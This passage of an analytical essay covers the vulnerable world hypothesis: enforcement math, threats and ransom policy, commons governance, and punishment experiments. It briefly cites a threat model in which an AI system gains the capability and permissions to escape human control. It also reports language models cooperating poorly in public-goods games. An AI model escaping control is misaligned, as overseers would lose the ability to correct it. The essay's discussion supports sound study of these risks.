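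The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that governments could shrink the apocalyptic residual. He thinks totalitarianism radicalises many of the people in this group, so opposing it would reduce the danger without mass surveillance. His main illustration is a character in a Chinese science fiction novel who turns against humanity after the Red Guards kill her father. The mechanism is plausible, but a novel isn't evidence of how common it is.

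Bostrom doubts that shrinking the group would help much. Halving it prevents disaster only if the remaining half is too small to cause it, and nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. Suppose the number is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10,000, so that it is as likely to fall between 1 and 10 as between 1,000 and 10,000. If there are 10,000 willing attackers, halving their number prevents disaster only when the technology requires between 5,000 and 10,000 of them, which happens about 7.5% of the time. This is close to Bostrom's estimate that halving the group would reduce the risk by 5% or 10%.

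Other critics doubt that destruction is getting easier. In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson says nobody has shown him a data series in which small groups become able to do more harm over time. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who looked for a trend in the harm small groups can do and found no strong one. Powerful weapons have generally needed large support teams. The AI-run cyberattacks of 2026 came later, but they did too little economic damage to establish a trend.

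In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) explains why a long safe period may be weak evidence about what a deliberate search will find. People rarely discover dangerous weapons by accident. They use a new understanding of nature to direct their search. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire would be unknown there, and the inhabitants might think it impossible. Once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could use a spark and a little oxygen to start a fire that spread across the planet. Nielsen hasn't checked the chemistry in detail, but the example doesn't depend on it.

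Hanson's evidence does count against confidence that the world is already vulnerable, but Bostrom isn't confident of that. He calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen adds that we can't test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all the technologies people might ever invent.

### Why Bostrom turns to policing and global governance

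Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. Stopping technological progress would be nearly impossible and a disaster in itself. He favours slowing the most dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, but this won't be enough if a weapon remains much easier to build than any defence against it. Changing motives would help more when the danger comes from a few governments than when it comes from thousands of unknown individuals.

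That leaves policing and governance. A Type 1 vulnerability calls for policing, because a state has to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack. Whether it can depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether they look different from harmless activity. Bostrom's most extreme illustration is a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears cameras and microphones. A less dangerous technology would require less surveillance.

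Domestic policing does little about a Type 2a vulnerability, because the states themselves are the danger. States might deter one another, for instance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, but Bostrom thinks a reliable solution requires an institution that can stop any state from using the technology destructively, with inspections as intrusive as necessary. Some dangers require both domestic policing and such an institution. For example, if one person with a pathogen could kill billions, a single country that refused to monitor its laboratories would endanger all the others.

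Prevention is easier when destructive power depends on something governments can control. Nielsen recounts that Ted Taylor, who designed American nuclear weapons, believed someone with about a dozen kilograms of plutonium oxide, some high explosive and a few items from a hardware shop could make a crude bomb. Knowing this is of little use to a terrorist without the plutonium, which is hard to make and closely controlled. Guarding one scarce material is far less intrusive than watching everyone who visits a hardware shop.

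Bostrom accepts that such measures are the sensible place to start. In biology, a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so customers wouldn't need their own synthesis machines. Laboratories could run background checks on staff and keep track of dangerous materials. But he cautions that these measures cover only some of the possible dangers and would not help against a weapon made from materials that are already widely available.

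Ćirković thinks we could predict dangers by mapping how technologies depend on one another. Governments could then see which lines of research lead towards a black ball and control those, instead of monitoring everybody. But the map would also help anyone who wanted to build the most dangerous technologies. Nielsen thinks something like this happened with AI, where early warnings seem to have inspired several people interested in power to found what became the leading companies.

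Timing is also a problem. Bostrom thinks protection could be needed within hours or days of discovering a vulnerability, while a system for intercepting attacks would take years to build. A coalition may therefore be too late if it waits for clear evidence, but if it builds the system earlier, it may pay for something it never needs.

### How much interdiction is enough

Suppose reckless actors make 100 attempts at something dangerous, and each attempt has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody stops it. If the coalition stops a fraction s of the attempts, the chance of surviving all of them is

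(1 − 0.1 × (1 − s))^100.

With no enforcement, the chance of survival is about 0.003%. Stopping 90% of attempts, which would be an outstanding record for most police forces, raises it to only about 37%, because ten attempts still get through on average and each has a 10% chance of disaster. Stopping 99% raises it to about 90%, and stopping 99.9% to about 99%. If there were ten times as many attempts, the coalition would have to cut the share it misses to a tenth to keep the same odds.

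The physician John Sotos (2017) uses a similar formula in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* to estimate how long a civilisation might last. If E actors can each end civilisation, and each has a probability P of doing so in any year, the chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(E × y). The median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years.

To estimate E, Sotos counted the people who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and found about 180,000. If all of them could end civilisation, each one's chance of doing so would have to be below about one in 26 million per year for civilisation's median lifetime to exceed a century. No known genetic technique gives them this power, so this is a warning about a hypothetical technology. Sotos also notes that, for a given average P, survival is less likely when P varies between actors. In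 the extreme case, one capable person who is certain to act would end civilisation even if everyone else showed restraint.

Both formulas assume that attempts are independent, which they often won't be. If all 100 attempts use the same technology, they may all be dangerous or all be harmless. Suppose the technology has a 10% chance of being deadly and is otherwise safe. If it is deadly, a single attempt that gets through kills everyone. Each attempt on its own still has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, but the overall result is very different.

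| Share of attempts stopped | Chance of survival if the dangers are independent | Chance of survival if the danger is shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.003% | 90% |
| 90% | 37% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 94% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99% |

The objection is right that the simple formula can greatly exaggerate the danger, but that doesn't make weak enforcement more useful. When the danger is shared, stopping 90% of attempts achieves almost nothing, because if the technology is deadly, one of the remaining attempts will almost certainly cause the disaster.

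Attempts can also influence one another. A near miss might frighten governments into tightening their controls, an effect Sotos leaves out of his model. But governments can learn from experience only if the first few disasters are small enough to survive. A successful attack, by contrast, might inspire imitators, as Bostrom expects would happen after someone used an easily made nuclear weapon.

### Careless and mistaken actors

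Many dangerous attempts may come from people who don't want a catastrophe. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a future "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could obtain, the capability, resources and permissions to escape human control. Misalignment or a simple malfunction would then be enough to cause a catastrophe. The company running the system might be careless, or it might have checked thoroughly and reached the wrong conclusion.

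Careless companies usually have something to lose, so liability can influence them even when it doesn't cover the full harm. Shavell finds that liability works better if careful companies are exempt. Suppose the electricity company has $300 million instead of $100 million. If it must pay for any accident, the $2 million safety system saves it only $1.5 million in expected liability, so it won't buy the system. If it must pay only when it hasn't installed the system, buying the system removes the whole $3 million of expected liability and is worth the cost.

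A government could also require companies to insure themselves against the full harm they might cause. The premium would reflect the possible damage to others, and each company would have to decide whether the activity was still worthwhile. But Shavell shows that compulsory insurance can backfire if insurers can't tell how careful their customers are. A fully insured company that pays the same premium however careful it is has no financial reason to take care. This could easily happen with AI, since insurers might find it hard to judge a developer's safety testing. Insurance is also no use against extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

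Licensing avoids some of these problems because a company has to take precautions before it starts. But, as Shavell notes, the regulator has to know which precautions to require. A licensed company can also have too much incentive to go ahead, because it only has to follow the rules and doesn't pay for the remaining risk.

People who misjudge a risk need better evidence more than stronger incentives. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists calculated that the explosion would be equivalent to about 6 million tonnes of TNT, and at most 8 million. It was 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The threat of a fine might have made the scientists recheck their work, but the error would have remained unless someone questioned that assumption.

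The danger grows with the number of groups that can act on their own judgement. Suppose 20 laboratories are considering the same dangerous experiment, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one will go ahead is about 64%. Bostrom calls this the "unilateralist's curse". The laboratories could largely avoid it by sharing their evidence and agreeing to proceed only if most thought the experiment was safe, although this would not protect them from an error they all shared.

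A careful company that gambles only to keep up with its competitors would welcome a rule that bound everyone, whereas an indifferent actor would try to evade it. Regulators can't always tell the two apart, because an indifferent actor can also buy insurance and apply for a licence, and it may behave well as long as it expects to be caught if it doesn't.

Even so, dissuading the careless and the mistaken makes it much easier to stop the rest. Suppose liability, licensing or evidence would persuade the people behind 90 of the 100 attempts in the earlier example to give up. For about a 90% chance of survival, the coalition would then need a 99% chance of stopping each of the remaining ten attempts, instead of a 99.9% chance of stopping each of a hundred.

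## Making threats unprofitable

An actor making a threat has to announce it, because nobody will make concessions to prevent something they haven't heard about, whereas an actor planning a dangerous gamble has good reason to hide it. The coalition can therefore respond to a threat by refusing to concede, which would be useless against a gambler.

### Threats, warnings and penalties

A threat is a conditional commitment to do harm that the threatener would not otherwise choose, made to extract a concession. A kidnapper who says he will kill a hostage unless the family pays is making a threat, because killing the hostage would normally gain him nothing and lengthen his prison sentence.

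Someone who gives a warning isn't committing to anything new. A company that truthfully tells its workers it can't afford to keep a factory open at higher wages is warning them. It is threatening them if it would lose money by closing the factory and plans to do so only to punish them. A fair bargaining demand involves no extra harm. If a seller won't take less than £200 for a bicycle, a buyer who walks away is no worse off than if the two had never met.

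Penalties are hard to tell apart from threats. A judge who commits to fining a factory if it poisons a river is also committing to harm she would not otherwise choose, in the hope of changing what the factory does. The difference is what the other side has to give up. A kidnapper wants money that the family would have kept if he had left them alone, while the judge only wants the factory to stop harming the people downstream.

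This distinction works only if people agree about who is entitled to what. If the coalition punished a rival for settling empty galaxies, the rival could reasonably call that extortion, since nobody owned the galaxies. The coalition would have a better case if the same rule bound its own members.

A penalty can also be objectionable because of who would suffer it. In 1970 the Tupamaros, a guerrilla group in Uruguay, kidnapped the American adviser Dan Mitrione. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) cites diplomatic cables indicating that the United States urged Uruguay to threaten to execute prominent Tupamaro prisoners if the group murdered him. The purpose was to prevent a murder, but the penalty would have fallen on prisoners rather than on the kidnappers.

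Interdiction is not a threat, because it isn't conditional. A coalition that confiscates a doomsday weapon would do so whatever the owner offered.

### Removing the means

Rivals who can all hurt one another may agree to disarm. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes disarmament as a game in which players take turns giving up some of their possible actions. Each player has to verify the other's last step before taking the next, and no step may leave either player better off stopping than continuing. For example, if one country scrapped most of its warheads first, its rival would have a good reason to keep its own.

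Such a sequence doesn't always exist, and in general it is computationally hard to find out whether one does. But players can always reach cooperation if they can also give up the option of choosing their actions at random. Conitzer and Oesterheld suggest that AI systems might do this by taking turns to commit lines of code that rule out certain behaviour.

This helps only when both sides want to disarm. A small group with the world's only doomsday weapon would lose its bargaining power by giving the weapon up, so the coalition would have to take it away or stop the group from building it.

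The history of kidnapping suggests that force can work when negotiation fails. Brazil's government released 15 prisoners in 1969 for the American ambassador, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss. It followed each release with a crackdown, and reportedly arrested 8,000 people around the time of the last kidnapping. The guerrillas lost the wider conflict even though they had won every negotiation. Jenkins concludes that catching kidnappers and breaking up their organisations did more to reduce kidnapping than any policy on concessions. But Brazil's police often used torture, and Argentina's military government used its campaign against guerrillas to destroy all opposition.

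### A policy of never paying

Suppose a threatener spends 5 to make a threat and demands 40. Carrying out the threat costs the target 60 and an ordinary threatener another 10. A second kind of threatener gains 20 from doing the harm, perhaps because it wants publicity.

| Outcome | Ordinary threatener | Threatener who gains from the harm | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target pays | 35 | 35 | −40 |
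| Target refuses, and the threatener does the harm | −15 | 15 | −60 |
| Target refuses, and the threatener backs down | −5 | −5 | 0 |

A target that decides case by case, and believes the threatener is serious, will give in, because giving in loses it 40 and refusing loses it 60. The threatener can predict this, so it makes the threat. But an ordinary threatener that knows the target never gives in can only lose by trying. Nobody then tests the target's policy, so the target loses nothing by having it.

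It fails if the threatener has doubts. If an ordinary threatener who would carry out the threat thinks the target will pay with probability p, it expects

35p − 15(1 − p) = 50p − 15,

which is positive when p is above 30%. A bluffer, who would back down, needs only a 12.5% chance of payment. The United States gave kidnappers reason for doubt in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to free American hostages in Lebanon. Kidnappers released some hostages and took others.

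The policy also fails against a threatener who committed itself before learning of the policy, for instance by building a machine that will release a pathogen unless someone pays. Refusing then leaves the target 20 worse off than paying, so it is worthwhile only if it discourages other threateners. Since each successful threat leaves the target 40 worse off, every two refusals would have to prevent at least one successful threat.

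Refusal can't deter a threatener who gains from the harm, because the threatener makes 15 from carrying it out even if nobody pays. Strictly speaking, this actor is offering to call off an attack it would make anyway. Jenkins thinks the main reason American policy might not deter kidnappers is that they are indifferent to it. Terrorists may want publicity, a human shield against bombing, or an excuse to kill hostages and blame the government for refusing to negotiate. Other kidnappers may never have heard of the policy. Remote tribal groups or individuals carried out 18 of 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016.

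### Punishing threats and reducing the harm

A government can also make threats unprofitable by punishing the people who make them, even if the targets pay. In the example, a threatener who is sure of payment gains 35, so a 50% chance of capture would deter them if the penalty were greater than 70. American families often pay ransoms in domestic kidnappings, sometimes with the FBI's help, but kidnapping for ransom is still uncommon in the United States. Jenkins attributes this to the high chance of capture and severe punishment.

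But a heavy penalty for making a threat can leave the threatener with little more to lose by carrying it out. *Evidence of marginal deterrence* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2015) examines Italian kidnappings between 1960 and 2012. Deaths became more common after Italy increased the penalty for kidnapping, and less common after it increased the penalty for murder. A coalition should therefore keep a much heavier penalty in reserve for those who carry out their threats, which is impossible if the threatened harm would also destroy the coalition.

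Reducing the possible harm makes a threat easier to refuse. If the target in the example could limit its loss to 30, it would refuse a demand for 40 without needing any policy. The threatener could then ask for 29, so the threat would be less profitable but still worth making. To remove the incentive, the target would have to cut its possible loss below 5, the cost of making the threat. Backups can similarly limit a company's loss when a criminal encrypts its files, but they don't help if the criminal has copied the files and threatens to publish them.

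### Bargaining without rewarding threats

The mathematician John Nash proposed that two bargainers should choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains, measured from what each would get if the talks failed. Suppose a minority has 1% of the world and a majority has 99%. If both keep what they have when talks fail, there is nothing to gain and the shares stay the same. If the minority can commit to destroying everything when talks fail, both would get 0. The product of their gains is then x(100 − x), where x is the minority's percentage share, and it is largest when x is 50. If the threat is credible, Nash's solution therefore gives the even split in Christiano's example.

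The economist John Harsanyi later extended Nash's approach to cases where the players choose what they will do if talks fail. When they can divide the gains freely, as here, the threatener gets half the difference between the harm to the other side and the harm to itself, so it gets nothing from a threat that would hurt both sides equally. The minority gets (99 − 1)/2, or 49 percentage points.

In theory nobody gets hurt, because both sides foresee the threats and agree immediately. But everyone has an incentive to prepare ways to do one-sided damage, and real bargainers may misjudge each other.

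A threat-resistant solution tries to remove this incentive. It measures each side's gains relative to what would happen if nobody did harm merely to influence the talks. In the example, that leaves the shares at 1 and 99, whatever the minority threatens to do. The solution should also let honest bargainers reach a deal when they disagree about what is fair. Suppose two partners can earn 100 together and nothing apart. One thinks an even split is fair, but the other demands 60. If the first accepts that demand 80% of the time, the other gets only 48 on average and would do better by asking for 50. The partners still reach a deal four times out of five, whereas they would never reach one if the first always refused. The first would have to accept larger demands less often to keep them unprofitable.

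It is hard to know what the other side would do if it weren't bargaining. A threatener can claim that it enjoys destruction for its own sake, which would make the destruction part of the starting point. An AI developer might even build a system that does enjoy it.

### The race to commit first

A policy of refusal works only if the threatener learns of it before committing itself. If the threatener in the table has already bound itself to do the harm if refused, the target's best response to that one threat is to pay. If the target has already bound itself to refuse, an ordinary threatener's best response is to do nothing. Each side therefore wants to commit first. If both commit before seeing the other's choice, the threatener loses 15 and the target loses 60, the worst result for both.

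This is a commitment race, and it rewards haste. A coalition that rushes to adopt a rule against giving in may define threats too broadly and refuse fair demands. The coalition's one advantage is that it can announce its policy before a particular threatener exists, so anyone thinking of building a doomsday weapon could take the policy into account.

AI systems might avoid some races by reading each other's code. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss this using the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Suppose each player submits a program that can read the other's program. If each program runs the other to predict its move, neither ever finishes. One solution is a program that cooperates immediately 1% of the time, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move.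 When two of these programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates immediately and the others copy it, so both programs cooperate.

Programs like these can adjust to each other's policies, so neither side has to commit first. But a threatener could still submit a program that makes its demand without reading any other program. The coalition would then still have to make sure that the threatener didn't gain by ignoring the coalition's policy.

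### When governments forbid payment

In 1991 Italy passed a law requiring the authorities to freeze the assets of kidnap victims and their close families. Until then, magistrates could decide case by case. Barbieri and Mete (2021), in *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, examined figures on 688 kidnappings for ransom between 1968 and 2012. Kidnappings averaged 46 a year from 1974 to 1984 and ten a year from 1985 to 1994, then largely stopped. Because most of the fall came before 1991, Barbieri and Mete call the law "a weak explanatory factor". They give more weight to political pressure and tougher law enforcement, and think it highly likely that people kept paying ransoms after the law passed.

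Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2012), in *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration*, studied 134 kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010 that the victims survived. In their main analysis, the law allowing authorities to freeze families' money had no clear effect on how long kidnappings lasted. But kidnappings of four days or fewer became more common, perhaps because kidnappers wanted the money before the authorities could freeze it. Others lasted a very long time, possibly because families had to borrow secretly from friends. Only about 17 of the cases came after the law, so these results are tentative.

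Studies of international hostage-taking disagree about whether refusing to pay protects a country's citizens. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, compared groups of countries that made concessions more or less often. They estimated that kidnappers' successes in negotiations led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group. From 1978 to 2013, the range was 26% to 57%. Sandler told Horner (2016), in *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, that each concession leads to about one more kidnapping. Even so, the United States had more victims than any other country after 2001, with 84.

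Jenkins describes two studies that found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. One, by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton at West Point, found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of those from other Western countries. The other, New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, covered 1,185 Western hostages and found that 43% of the Americans had died, were still captive or unaccounted for. Refusing to pay may have contributed to these outcomes, but so may the groups' hostility to the United States.

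These findings may conflict less than they seem to. If kidnappers take whichever foreigners they can find, a ransom paid by one country encourages them to kidnap people from every country. A country that refuses to pay then bears all the harm of refusing but gets only part of the benefit.

Argentina shows what can happen when members of a coalition pay separately. When the government refused concessions in the early 1970s, guerrillas began kidnapping company executives instead. Companies paid, and demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Uruguay's Tupamaros needed about 30 bank robberies to raise $1 million, while Argentine guerrillas could raise more than that from one kidnapping.

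Britain is about to face the same problem with ransomware, malicious software that criminals use to lock or steal data and then demand payment. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) announced plans in December to ban payments by public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, and by operators of critical infrastructure. The ban is not yet law, so nobody knows how well it will work. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, notes that other organisations could still pay and tell the government afterwards. An earlier proposal would have made them notify officials first, but the new plans don't mention this requirement. The government also won't publish a full list of the infrastructure operators covered, so attackers may not know which operators are banned from paying.

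In the table, an attack costs 5 and demands 40, so it is profitable if more than one victim in eight pays. If the ban covers half the victims and a third of the others pay, one in six pays overall, so attackers who can't tell the two groups apart will keep attacking both. If they could tell, they would have a reason to leave hospitals alone and concentrate on companies that can pay.

A coalition could forbid all its members to pay, but Italy's experience suggests that desperate people will look for ways around such a rule. It could also compensate members who refuse. In the example, a member loses 40 by paying and 60 by refusing, so compensation of 25 would make refusing the better choice. Compensation would also give members a reason to report threats, unlike Italy's law, which led families to hide what they were doing. However, money can't make up for some losses, such as the death of a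 relative.

### Threats against the whole world

A coalition member who pays to stop a threat against the whole world saves everyone, unlike a family that ransoms only its own relative. The payment would look generous, and the other members might be grateful for it. The coalition's refusal to pay would therefore be believable only if no member could afford to pay alone, or if the coalition could stop members from doing so.

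It would also be much harder to stick to the policy. A government that refuses to ransom a hostage can hope that its reputation will protect other people later, but a reputation is no use if the world is destroyed. Suppose the 1% demand an even split and the coalition thinks they will carry out their threat with probability c. If the coalition refuses, it expects to keep 99(1 − c)% of the resources, compared with 50% if it gives in. If it cares only about resources, it should refuse when c is below about 49%. People who care more about survival than about resources would give in at a much lower risk, and the threatener knows this.

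But giving in might not end the danger. In 1988 the ’Ndrangheta, a mafia from Calabria, kidnapped a young man, Cesare Casella. Barbieri and Mete recount that his family paid a billion lire that August, but the kidnappers called it a first instalment and demanded two billion more. They held him for 743 days in all. A minority that had won half the world with a doomsday weapon would still have the weapon and could demand the other half. If the coalition ever did give in, it would need to get the weapon in return and then stop anyone else from building another.

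## Policing shared resources

A rival can ruin a coalition without threatening it, by using up a resource they both depend on. A commons is a resource, such as a fishery, a forest or groundwater, that shrinks with use and is hard to keep people from using. It lasts indefinitely if its users take no more than it can replace. A user who doesn't care whether it lasts can take more, then spend the proceeds on taking even more.

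### A lake with ten fleets

Suppose a lake holds 1,000 tonnes of fish, the most it can support. Ten fleets fish it each year, and the remaining fish then increase by 25%, up to that limit. If each fleet catches 20 tonnes, 800 tonnes remain and grow back to 1,000, so the fleets can catch the same amount every year.

Suppose one fleet spends its profits on boats and doubles its catch every year, starting with 40 tonnes, while the other nine keep to 20 tonnes each. When there aren't enough fish for everyone, each fleet gets a share in proportion to what it tried to catch.

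| Year | Fish at the start (tonnes) | Reckless fleet's catch | Each careful fleet's catch | Fish at the start if all ten fleets double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 40 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 975 | 80 | 20 | 750 |
| 3 | 894 | 160 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 | 692 | 320 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 240 | 187 | 6 | 0 |

After five years the lake has no fish left. The reckless fleet has caught 787 tonnes and each careful fleet has caught 86. The reckless fleet can take its new boats to another lake.

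If the careful fleets copy their rival, the lake runs out of fish after two years instead of five, and each fleet lands 115 tonnes in total. That is more than the 86 tonnes each would land by staying careful, so they have a reason to join in if they can't stop the rival. But if someone did stop it, each careful fleet's total catch would pass 115 tonnes in the sixth year, and the lake would still have fish.

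### What Ostrom found in the field

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin described herders who ruin a shared pasture because each gains by adding animals. Many readers concluded that a government had to impose rules from outside. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom doubted this because anthropologists and historians kept describing villages that had managed fisheries and irrigation canals for generations.

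Ostrom and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies to find those detailed enough to compare. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had rules about who could fish and how, and these groups tended to handle overfishing better than the 11 without any. Among 178 groups of forest users, those that did more monitoring had denser forests, whether or not they were formally organised.

Elinor Ostrom hoped to identify the particular rules that worked, but they differed too much from place to place. The long-lasting systems instead shared more general features. They had clear boundaries around the resource and its users, and rules that suited local conditions. Most users could help change the rules. The people who monitored the resource and its users were users themselves or answered to them. Penalties started low and rose with repeated offences, and people could settle disputes quickly and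 cheaply. The government recognised the users' right to make rules, and larger systems had several layers of organisation.

A low first penalty makes sense among neighbours. Someone who takes too much water may have misread the schedule or had a bad harvest, and a small fine shows everyone that the monitors are paying attention without turning the offender into an enemy. Ostrom's team found no group that used a "grim trigger", in which one violation makes everyone stop cooperating for good, although economic theorists had often assumed that cooperation would depend on it.

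Rising penalties work less well on the reckless fleet. In its first four years it catches 20, 60, 140 and 300 tonnes more than its fair share. A fine that started at 5 tonnes and doubled with each offence would take only 5, 10, 20 and 40 tonnes, so the fleet would keep most of the excess and carry on. The communities Ostrom studied mostly dealt with people who planned to stay and cared about their reputations. A coalition facing an actor that plans to move on would need penalties that grow faster than the offence, or would have to exclude the actor early.

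Weak enforcement from outside can also do worse than no enforcement. Cárdenas, Stranlund and Willis (2000) ran an experiment in ten Colombian villages, where people decided how much time to spend harvesting a forest. In five villages, they could talk to each other between rounds. In the other five, they faced a rule limiting their time, with a one in 16 chance of inspection each round and a penalty for exceeding the limit. The villagers with the rule took more from the forest than those who could only talk.

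### Talking and punishing in the laboratory

Field studies can't easily separate the effect of penalties from everything else a community does. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested talking and punishing separately and then together. Eight people each had 25 tokens a round, which they could put into a safe investment or a common resource. If the group put X tokens into the resource, its total gain over the safe investment, in cents, was

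18X − 0.25X².

The gain peaks at 324 cents, when players put in 36 tokens in total. If each player maximised their own earnings, they would put in eight tokens each, or 64 in all, and the gain would fall to 128 cents. At 72 tokens, the gain is zero.

Players in some groups could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents. They often did, although a purely selfish player never would, because one player pays the fee and everyone shares the benefit.

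| Condition | Share of the maximum gain | After subtracting fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talking and no fines | −3% | −3% |
| Fines only | 39% | The improvement disappears |
| Repeated discussion only | 62% | 62% |
| One discussion, then fines | 85% | 69% |
| Fines that the group chose for itself | 93% | About 90% |

Fines alone made people more restrained, but the players spent so much punishing each other that they ended up no better off. Some of the fines were what Ostrom called "blind revenge". Players who had been fined couldn't tell who had fined them, so they fined the people who had taken least, guessing that these were the ones who disapproved. Groups that first agreed on what each member should do had less to punish.

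The best results came from experienced players who could design their own system. Four of six groups agreed on a joint plan and a scale of fines, and their members broke the plan only 4% of the time. The two groups that didn't agree reached 56% of the maximum. Agreement wasn't randomly assigned, so the four groups that agreed may have been more cooperative to begin with. The experiment also makes punishment look more wasteful than it has to be, because nobody received the fines, whereas a real community could use them to pay its monitors.

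Other experimenters have studied punishment with the public goods game, in which people contribute to something shared instead of taking from it. In a common version, each of four players has 20 tokens. The experimenter multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally, so a player who contributes c tokens earns

20 − c + 0.4 × (total contributions).

Each token a player contributes lowers that player's earnings by 0.6 but raises the group's total earnings by 0.6. If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 32 instead of 20, but any one player would earn even more by contributing nothing while the others contributed everything.

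In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had 240 students play this game with strangers they would never meet again. In half the rounds, players could pay one token to take three from someone else. They had nothing to gain, since the person they punished would only behave better towards other people, but 84% of players punished someone at least once. In the last round with punishment, 78% of players contributed at least 15 tokens, while 59% contributed nothing in the last round without it.

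People will also move to a group that punishes. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) let 84 people choose before each of 30 rounds between a group that allowed punishments and rewards and a group that allowed neither. Only about a third chose the sanctioning group at first, but by the end 93% were in it. Its members contributed about 18 of their 20 tokens on average, while contributions in the other group fell almost to zero. This is encouraging for a coalition that hopes its rules will attract members. However, once the contributors had left, the free-riders could exploit only each other, whereas the reckless fleet can stay outside the coalition and keep fishing the same lake.

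People who have the power to punish sometimes use it against cooperators. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the four-player game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. In some cities, players often punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishment. With the same rules and power to punish, average contributions ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston. Punishing cooperators was more common where people had less faith in the rule of law and were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. A coalition that lets its members punish each other therefore can't assume they will do so to protect the commons.

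### Who pays for enforcement

Suppose a patrol boat could stop the reckless fleet on the lake, at a yearly cost equal to 30 tonnes of fish. It would protect the 20 tonnes a year that each of the nine careful fleets catches, or 180 tonnes in total. A fleet that paid the whole cost itself would lose 10 tonnes a year. If all nine shared the cost, each would pay about 3.3 tonnes to protect 20. But each fleet would be protected whether or not it paid, so it would prefer to let the others pay.

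This is the second-order free-rider problem. An ordinary free-rider takes too many fish, while a second-order free-rider obeys the fishing rules but leaves enforcing them to others. The fleets could punish those who don't pay for the patrol, but someone would have to pay for the punishment too.

Experiments suggest several solutions. Fehr and Gächter's players punished out of anger, without calculating whether it paid. Punishing costs little when nearly everyone obeys, so a group that gets through the expensive early period may find enforcement easy to sustain. A group can also replace individual punishment with a formal scheme that everyone has to fund. When experimenters let groups vote on such schemes, most adopted a deterrent scheme if it cost about 10% of the potential gains from cooperation, but preferred to leave punishment to individuals if it cost 40%.

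A large member might also pay for everyone. If one careful fleet caught 90 tonnes a year, it would gain 60 tonnes by buying the patrol boat itself. The smaller fleets would get free protection but would depend on a boat they didn't control.

### Language models as players

A coalition that includes AI systems might expect them to do some of the punishing. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in a version of Gürerk's game. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of the same model chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. They could not talk to each other and had no stated goal. A player could pay one token to take three away from another player or to give another player one. Each player would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed fully, and 40 if nobody contributed.

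| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in Gürerk's experiment | 18.3 | 93% (by the end) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (high reasoning setting) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

Llama contributed as much as the humans, but it hardly ever punished other players. Llama and GPT-4o relied on rewards, which only move a token from one player to another. Rewards worked among copies of a cooperative model, but no player in these groups was trying to exploit the others.

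The models trained to reason step by step before answering (o1 and o3-mini) were often worse at cooperating. o1-mini contributed five tokens or fewer in about 69% of its choices. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation. However, o3-mini at its high setting contributed nearly as much as GPT-4o. It still earned only 37 tokens a round, less than it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

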